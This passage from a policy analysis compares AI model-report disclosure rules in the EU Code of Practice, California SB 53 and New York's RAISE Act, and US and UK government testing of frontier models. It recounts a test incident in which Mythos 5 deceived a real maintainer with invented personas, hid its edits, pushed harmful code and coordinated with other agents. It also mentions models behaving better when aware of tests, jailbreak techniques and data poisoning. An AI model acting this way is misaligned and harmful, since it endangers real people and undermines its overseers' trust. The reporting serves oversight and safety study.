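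The interim version does not have to contain the test results, so for three weeks the public can have more information about a model's scores than the developer has filed with the regulator. Anyone, including staff at the AI Office, could read OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra on the day of release.

The chapter requires access to the report "without redactions", except those required by national security laws that bind the signatory. A developer cannot redact text to protect trade secrets or to keep details of a safeguard from leaking. The exception could matter for American companies because the US government now tests models in classified settings, and a developer may be legally barred from sharing what it learned there.

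A company can also protect a secret by leaving it out of the report, which is easier than redacting it. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of the architecture and of future plans, so a signatory can comply without including the sensitive details. The ban on redactions stops a company from deleting passages from a finished document, but it has less effect on what the company chooses to write there.

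A signatory must also update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that new evidence has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. A serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method could be enough. If the signatory changes the model in a way that requires an update to the report, it must finish that update before the changed version goes on sale. For its most capable models, it must in any case send a new version of the report every six months. There are exceptions, for instance when the model has not changed or a stronger model will replace it within a month.

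Otherwise the deadlines are flexible. The company should complete an update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and must share it within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed when the company's own management approves the text, so the company controls when the five days begin.

### The summary that the public may get

The duty to publish is far weaker. A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only if and "insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The chapter does not specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the signatory makes the first judgement.

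A company that wanted to publish nothing could argue that assessing the model is the regulator's job, that the regulator has the full report, and that a public summary adds nothing to the assessment. Others could reply that independent researchers often find problems that companies and officials miss, so publication nearly always helps. This broader reading seems better, and the chapter's introduction supports it by directing signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the wording still gives a reluctant company a respectable argument, and the AI Office would have to decide whether it was worth contesting.

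Even where the condition applies, the summary need only contain high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards and security measures. A signatory can leave out the individual scores, the random samples, the system prompt, its account of how it reached its decision and the conditions that would make it reconsider. It may also remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The publication rule does not require the company to mark or explain these removals, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a subject was removed or was never in the full report. A signatory does not have to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

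### The public record on Claude Opus 4.6, item by item

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes the company's case for accepting the risks, so it is a harder test of what the Code's list adds than a system card would be. The table compares some of the items the Code requires with what Anthropic and METR have published about the model.

| Model Report item | Public? | What outsiders can read |
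|---|---|---|
| Why the risks are acceptable | Partly | A rating for sabotage and a long argument for it, with three passages cut |
| Safety measures and their limits | Partly | Filters cover "much, but not all" of the training data, with no figure for the remainder |
| Protection of model weights | At least partly | An appendix on the subject |
| The subject of appendix 7.7, possibly also security | Not at all | A line in the table of contents |
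| Outside evaluators' reports | Fully, for METR's reviews of sabotage and automated research | METR published them itself |
| What outside evaluators received | Mostly, for the sabotage review | METR disclosed that it had five unpublished passages, an internal review and answers to its questions |
| Updates when the argument weakens | Partly, after a delay | The August report, with a higher rating for February |

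The AI Office would gain the most information in the rows about safeguards and security. Anthropic said it cut the three passages to protect intellectual property, which the Code does not accept as a reason for cuts in a Model Report. If Anthropic used the same text for the AI Office, it would have to restore the passages. But it could also have written a separate report that never contained them, and an official who wanted to know the size of the gap in the filters would then have to ask.

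The row on updates is probably more important. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which the February report overlooked, seem to clearly call for an update under the Code, because they undermine the company's argument for accepting the risk. The public could read about them in the August report. The AI Office should have heard earlier, although "reasonable amount of time" leaves room to dispute how much earlier.

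### What the AI Office can ask for, and from whom

Besides the Model Report, signatories must keep a detailed description of each model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, and its tests and safety measures, and hand these over on request. This closes much of the loophole left by the words "high-level", provided that the AI Office knows what to request. Signatories must keep the documents for at least ten years after the model goes on sale and be able to show how they reached their key decisions about risk. The Code's separate Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) adds general documentation about the model, which the AI Office can request for itself or for national authorities.

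Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. An evaluation would give the office evidence it gathered itself, but until then nearly everything in its files comes from the developer.

In return, the chapter promises signatories that the AI Office will keep what they send confidential under Article 78 of the Act, which requires the Commission and others who apply the law to protect trade secrets, source code and similar information. Article 78 does not give outsiders a right to learn what officials concluded from that information.

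The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including Microsoft, that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the Model Report requirement. Most of the 21 will probably never have to file a Model Report. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, although they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute.

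Like Meta, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code. The Act still binds them if they offer such models in the EU, but they have to prove compliance another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, because regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. If a company hasn't signed, officials can't count on receiving a standard report when its model goes on sale.

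Outsiders will find it hard to know how many Model Reports the AI Office has received, because the chapter does not require the company or the AI Office to announce them. A signatory could presumably publish its summary inside a system card, where readers might not recognise that a legal duty prompted it. Formal requests are also hard to count because the Commission prefers "technical compliance dialogues", and an official who can get an answer in a meeting does not need to issue a request. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. A lack of announced requests would therefore be poor evidence that officials had asked for nothing.

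### California's public documents

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

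With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer's report can contain little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require it to name those evaluators or report what they found. The single sentence about government testing in OpenAI's o1 system card might be nearly enough to meet the requirement on outside evaluators.

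The law accepts a system card as a transparency report if the card contains the required information. For companies that already publish long cards, the main change is legal liability. A large developer now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. These penalties give readers some reason to trust a card more than before, although only the state's Attorney General can sue, and $1 million is a small sum for a company of this size.

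Developers may redact these public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They may not redact for any other reason, whereas the list of reasons in Anthropic's voluntary policy is open-ended. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and must keep the removed text for five years.

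Nobody in the state government automatically gets to read the unredacted text. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, which would explain the five-year retention requirement. But the act doesn't require officials to routinely compare the redacted and unredacted versions, so California's regulator usually starts from the same redacted document as everyone else.

### What only California officials see

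California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law treats models getting round a company's internal oversight as one of these risks. The public can read in a company's framework how it says it manages this risk, but only the state receives the company's conclusions.

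According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and instead had developers send confidential summaries to the state. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The summaries, incident reports and reports from employees are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that releasing this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Some of it surely could, but the exemption covers each document as a whole, including parts that would be harmless to release. By contrast, a company that cuts a line from its transparency report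 has to justify the cut.

Even within the state government, few people may read the internal-use summaries, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law allows the office to pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. A summary that might warn of the most serious danger could therefore stay with a few people at the office, who may not be AI specialists.

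The employee reports are unusual because they come from staff rather than the company. Staff who work on these risks may tell the Attorney General that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not stop them or punish them for it. For example, an engineer could report a quarterly summary they thought was misleading. From 2027, the Attorney General must report each year on these disclosures in anonymised, aggregated form.

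### Incidents, and the break-in that the law missed

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the narrow definition of such an incident, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A catastrophic risk counts once it has caused harm. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

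The gap became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. So OpenAI's public report on the break-in went beyond what the law required.

The EU Code has a much lower threshold for reporting. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These duties apply throughout a model's life, including its development, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have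 qualified. Signatories must also submit an analysis of the causes and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Under the present definition of an incident, the totals may well be zero or close to it, and readers could learn little from a zero about how often models break out of their tests.

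California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A court would have to decide whether a confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement creates such a conflict. The state's Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule does not require developers to send reports to California.

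### New York from January 2027

New York lawmakers settled the final text of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it closely follows California's law. An analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, found that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A system card satisfies the transparency report requirement in both states, and both allow redactions for the same reasons.

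The New York and California laws differ in their private filing requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start before the developer is certain, as soon as it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But the definition of an incident still mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so New York will get reports of the same kinds of rare events as California, only sooner.

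Large developers will also send New York quarterly summaries on internal use. The state's new oversight office, within the Department of Financial Services, may share these with other government agencies, including the Attorney General, so more officials could read them than in California. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. This would help states that have no such law, but it would not give the public access.

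Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and the first anonymised report to lawmakers is not due until 2028. However, the oversight office can write rules, including ones that create new duties to publish information after an incident, so it could expand the public record without new legislation. California's disaster agency has no comparable power under SB 53.

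The office is new and small, with its first full-time appointment reported in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

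### Where the law gives officials more than the public

The table sets the minimum that these laws make public beside what they add for officials. Companies often publish more than the minimum.

| Subject | Public by law | Extra for the AI Office | Extra for California and, from 2027, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Summaries | All relevant results, with random samples | None |
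| Reasons for release | Summary of risk assessments | Full justification and how the company decided | None |
| Text cut from public documents | In the two states, a reason for each cut | A full report, except for national security cuts | None as a matter of routine |
| Models used only internally | The developer's general approach | No Model Report until a model goes on sale | Quarterly summary |
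| Incidents | Nothing on individual cases by default | Reports within 2 to 15 days, including on cyberattacks | Reports within 15 days or 72 hours, mostly where there is death, injury or catastrophic harm |

Only the EU gives a regulator a clear legal right to more information about a model on sale than the public gets. The two states require little information about such a model beyond what the leading developers were already publishing. California's lawmakers more or less acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that the major companies had made published frameworks an industry practice but that not all developers reported consistently enough. A legal minimum is still useful against a company that would otherwise publish nothing or that later decides to stop.

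Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving government the power to verify their claims. The first half of that description fits better than the second, because SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model and no routine access to redacted text. The same report concludes that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller incident reporting. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That may be true, but it is an argument for disclosure, and the public can't read a confidential summary.

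California may close part of the gap. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations for state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, although the governor had recently signed laws on independent verification bodies and a register of AI auditors. Mandatory independent testing would give California evidence that does not come from the developer, which its system card rules and confidential summaries do not currently provide.

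Until then, the states' main advantage over the AI Office is the quarterly summary on internal use. The Code also covers internal use, but its Model Report is due only when a model goes on sale, and the company may have been using the model internally for months by then. A California official could learn of a danger during those months. However, the company decides how much to tell the official, since the law sets no minimum length or contents for the summary and does not require the company to send the assessment behind it.

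## How much of what they learn the US and UK governments publish

European and US state laws now set rules for what developers must file and publish. Apart from freedom-of-information requests, little requires the American and British governments to publish what they find in their own tests of models. In 2026, the American center stopped publishing its research, while UK AISI publicly described a serious accident in one of its own tests within a week of noticing it.

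### More than 40 American evaluations and a few reports

NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that the American side had completed more than 40 evaluations. The well-known public reports are far fewer. US AISI and UK AISI published joint reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on o1 in late 2024, and CAISI later published the reports on DeepSeek's models that Senator Budd praised in his letter. CAISI may have published others that drew less attention, but even a total of ten reports would leave about three-quarters of the evaluations unpublished.

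This ratio is rough because NIST did not say what counts as one evaluation. Its announcement mentions tests before release, assessments after release and "other research" just before giving the total, so several evaluations might concern one model, and one report might draw on several evaluations. Some evaluations covered state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May, and outsiders can hardly notice a missing report on a model they don't know exists.

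Of the well-known reports, only the two from 2024 are about American models, and both predate the Trump administration. DeepSeek was easier to write about because anyone can download its models, so the center needed no agreement with the company and had no company secrets to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the center unreleased systems and versions with safeguards removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the companies' early agreements with NIST did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The center has therefore published most about models for which it probably held the least confidential material, so its public reports are a poor guide to what it learned from privileged access.

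Developers have instead published some of the American findings themselves, such as the flaw in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI described after fixing it. But developers choose which findings to describe.

The Associated Press story carried by ABC News compares this with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Someone choosing between two American AI models can't look up the center's results the way a car buyer can look up crash test results.

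### How the American reports stopped

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, is public, including its secrecy requirements. The White House put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the order's provisions on frontier models. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Through the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered before offering the government up to 30 days of early access. Under the order, none of this authorises compulsory licensing or checks before release.

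The Commerce Department, whose center had carried out the 40-odd evaluations, has only a consulting role in this work, through the head of NIST.

The order does not direct the center to stop publishing. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so the center could have complied and still reported on biology or on how well safeguards work. Officials may have had a reason to go further. For example, if the center published a model's cyber score and the government then treated that model as covered, readers might be able to infer something about where the classified threshold lies. But that reason would not apply to everything the center used to publish.

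The order also doesn't provide for sharing results with anyone beyond developers and researchers. A new clearinghouse is to find flaws in ordinary software and coordinate the patches, so the public could still get some benefit from the government's work with AI. The confidential record may well grow, because the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results.

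The Wall Street Journal revealed the pause in the center's reports about a week after the order. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people, as Hsiao (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Five months later, the Associated Press stated, without attributing it to anyone, that the center had stopped publishing its research. The halt is therefore well established, but accounts of who ordered it and why still depend on unnamed sources.

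When news emerged in August that the White House would keep the finished framework private, the only sources at first were three unnamed people who spoke to Axios. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* describes staff-level meetings where officials went over the document with industry, including staff from the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner with early access. The EU declined to comment, as did the White House at that stage, and the UK did not reply.

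In August, members of Congress, including Khanna, began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the center and received a general statement instead of specific answers. The statement mentioned a new AI body that the president calls the Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

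The firmest evidence of the US government's position comes from the Protect Democracy Project's freedom-of-information suit. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused in a letter to hand over key documents. The Information obtained the letter and reported on it on 2 November.

| Event in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Official text |
| Instruction to stop public reports, reported by 10 June | Several unnamed people. The Associated Press later confirmed that publication had stopped |
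| Framework finished and kept private, August | Three unnamed sources at first, then a White House official's defence of the decision |
| Questions from Congress, from August | Letters that the members published |
| Freedom-of-information suit, 1 September | Court complaint |
| Refusal to produce key documents, 30 October | Letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, seen by The Information |
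| Center asked to report informally to a White House office, reported 8 November | Two unnamed former officials |

The government has also asked for more information since the reports stopped. On 9 October the president's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The story doesn't mention any plan to publish the incident reports. A month earlier, the president had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

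### What UK AISI publishes, and when it leaves out the names

UK AISI publishes much more. How useful a publication is for judging a particular product depends heavily on whether it names the model.

The broadest publication is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research into more than 30 systems and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute combined the results to show trends and warned readers not to use them to compare particular models or developers. Many of the charts show only the best score that any model had reached by a given date.

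Pooling results across models has let UK AISI publish on subjects it had withheld for individual models. In 2024 it published no biology findings for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1, but the Trends Report describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent. The best models now score up to 60 percent higher than the experts, which would put the top score at about 61 percent.

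UK AISI has also published a result much closer to the danger that worries governments. It asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, with one group using frontier models and the other using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean that about 54 percent of the model group did. The result is more informative about misuse than the multiple-choice questions in the joint reports, but it doesn't identify which developer's model gave the help.

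The same problem affects the results on safeguards. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The report's summary doesn't name either model. Readers learn that safeguards can be made much stronger and that some developers' safeguards are much weaker than others', but they can't use this to choose a product or check a particular system card.

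UK AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the tests and have to trust that they measure what the institute thinks they do.

The institute does name models in other publications, especially on cyber and alignment. In November 2025 UK AISI described tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in simulated scenarios. It published the full methods about four months later, in an April technical report. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute checked whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The institute tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage.

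That same month, the institute published a blog post assessing Claude Mythos Preview, which it found to be "a step up over previous frontier models". MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* quotes the post but wrongly calls UK AISI a regulator. Counting the joint reports, the incident described below and the cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute has published something about at least ten named models. All ten come from Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that have described the closest cooperation with it.

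UK AISI's third kind of publication covers methods. One example, from February 2026, is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks (single attacks that work on many harmful requests) against the best-defended systems. Another is a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on how easily someone could corrupt a model by planting harmful examples in its training data. Publications like these can help outsiders run their own tests, but they don't make up for missing results on a model that outsiders can't use.

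### The Mythos 5 accident

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. As standard practice in its cyber testing, the institute allowed open internet access and disabled cyber classifiers to see the most the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents left the simulation's intended scope and targeted real people and organisations.

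UK AISI's *Incident Report* says staff learned of the incident on the morning of 28 July, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It published its account a week later, on 4 August, along with a technical report. Obsolete's newsletter article *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* gives the technical report's length as 35 pages and calls it admirably thorough.

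In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. It left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that several cases had come close to causing some.

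The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models, which the institute's main post doesn't name, took none in a combined 44 runs. That is too few runs to rule out a low rate, because models that took such actions in 7 percent of runs would still have about a 4 percent chance of showing none in 44 (0.93⁴⁴ ≈ 0.04). The evidence about any one of the five is weaker still, since each had only a fraction of those runs.

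UK AISI also acknowledged its own part. Mistakes in some task prompts made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent by the intended route. The agent had no instructions to stay off the wider internet or leave real people alone. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It promised tighter network controls and real-time monitoring, and said it was scoping an independent review with METR. It had also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

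The public could hardly have learned most of this any other way, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation. The agent left public traces on GitHub, which hosts the project, but the institute worked with GitHub to remove them.

Publishing within a week is very fast for a government, but it may be weak evidence of how quickly UK AISI publishes ordinary findings. Strangers had received the agent's messages, and GitHub had to be told, so the institute could not have counted on keeping the accident secret. It would be under much less pressure to publish a worrying biology score, which involves no strangers.

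Developers can be slower to publish, mainly because they may not notice an incident. A Claude model's break-in in January became public only in September, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The paper followed a much wider search that began with about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad.

### Two accounts in October

In August, UK AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed everything was part of the test. Anthropic added little at first. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a general statement about the need to discuss how to test capable agents safely. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the accident in two sentences and promised an analysis.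 In September, the company assessed its own incidents but left the British one for later.

Both organisations published their analyses on 23 October, 87 days after the institute detected the accident.

| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Simulated replays of the test, and questions to models about its scope | Transcripts of the nine Mythos 5 runs, one of them in depth |
| Judgement on Mythos 5 | Often attacked after deciding, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated | Severe overreach and dishonesty |
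| Other models | Similar results in models from several companies | Mythos 5 the most aggressive of those tested |
| Test conditions | Described mainly in August | Internet access deliberately on, a practice UK AISI has since ended |

The British researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the people it was deceiving were part of a simulation. If so, its conduct showed poor judgement about its surroundings but perhaps no willingness to hurt anyone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and observed the model's actions and reasoning. They also asked it directly about the same situations.

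Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, but its reasons did not support that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation for at least many of the runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes the claim that everything is simulated.

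Anthropic's account was harsher about its own product than one might expect. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports the verdict of severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic also went through the main transcript in detail and reported separately on the other eight. The British study found that models from other companies behaved in similar ways. A developer is badly placed to provide that finding, and Anthropic could have been accused of changing the subject if it had published that alone.

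The two accounts apparently disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they had become more aware of being tested. This description of the disagreement comes from XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a secondary source translated from Japanese. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were in a test. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test might behave badly with real users.

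Outsiders know about this disagreement because both sides published. If UK AISI had sent its findings to Anthropic in confidence and Anthropic had summarised them in a system card, readers might have learned only that the newer models attacked less.

### The request to test in America first

UK AISI can only publish about models it gets to test, so the White House's September request that American agencies go first could also have reduced what the public learned. Politico reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release the documents about the framework. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an unnamed senior official explained the policy to Politico, and that an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not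 reply to either outlet.

The American official's reasons were that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models, and that the developers are "American companies". The official added that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. If that is right, the policy can't always have kept models from UK AISI until release, since OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes UK AISI's results. American agencies may have tested that model early enough for UK AISI to test it before release too.

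Neither company explained publicly what it had agreed to. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 restricted the model to a set of American organisations while the company worked with the US government on wider access. This makes it more likely that the US government helped keep the model from UK AISI, although the announcement came more than three weeks before Politico's report and doesn't mention UK AISI. On 22 September, two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with these launches. It is less clear what UK AISI had been able to do with the three models by then.

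On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give the British early access without getting into trouble in Washington. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said publicly that UK AISI would keep its access before release, and credited close work with the US. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

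Since then, the sections on UK AISI's testing in the November system cards for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have supported what the minister said. But the institute's access is still voluntary, and another request from Washington could interrupt it. As long as the American center publishes nothing, any model that only American agencies test before release will reach the public without published government findings.

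## Whether fuller access lets governments judge a model better

An official with access to an unreleased model, or to one with its safeguards off, still has to work out how dangerous it is. That takes money, staff, time, skill and enough independence to report an unwelcome result. Someone also needs the power to act on that result.

### Money and staff

The American center's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That would put the British budget at around $80 million. The American center's money also has to cover much more than testing. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* mentions 17 assignments from the president's AI Action Plan, including work on voluntary standards and analysis of global competition in AI.

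Developers can spend far more on a single model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At $1.50 an hour, for example, the search would have cost about $1 million, a tenth of the center's allocation for the year. The center can look for things the company missed, but it can't afford to repeat many searches like this to check the results.

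The difference in budgets may show in what developers publish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the full card from July, lists three sections under UK AISI's name in its contents, on alignment, monitorability and safeguards. The American center appears in none of the headings, although it tested GPT-5.6 before the general release. Greater secrecy on the American side could explain this just as well as a smaller budget.

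Three people have run the center since April. Collin Burns served for four days and Chris Fall for three months, and then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. Khanna (2026) describes Fall's departure as a resignation but also cites public reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. UK AISI's 2025 work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took about three months, so a director who leaves that quickly might not stay long enough to complete one such project.

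The center has also lost staff, and by the end of September NIST listed all six of the center's teams as not hiring. The center's employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, which rules out many people in a field that recruits internationally.

The AI Office needs a different kind of staff, because its officials mostly read documents. They have to notice what a Model Report leaves out, since they get much of the remaining detail only on request. If there were 15 providers, the drafters' upper estimate, and each had one model that needed a new report every six months, the office would receive 30 long technical documents a year, before counting new models and incidents.

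### Time

Government testers usually get days or weeks with a model before its release, while users have months. Reports of new weaknesses can arrive soon after release, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Within three days of the launch, the government had heard of a narrower way around the safeguards that Amazon researchers had found.

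This suggests that a small group of experts with early access can learn whether a broad attack is easy to find but still miss most narrow ones. Finding the narrow ones probably depends more on how many people try than on how good their access is. This doesn't mean the earlier testing failed, since Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks.

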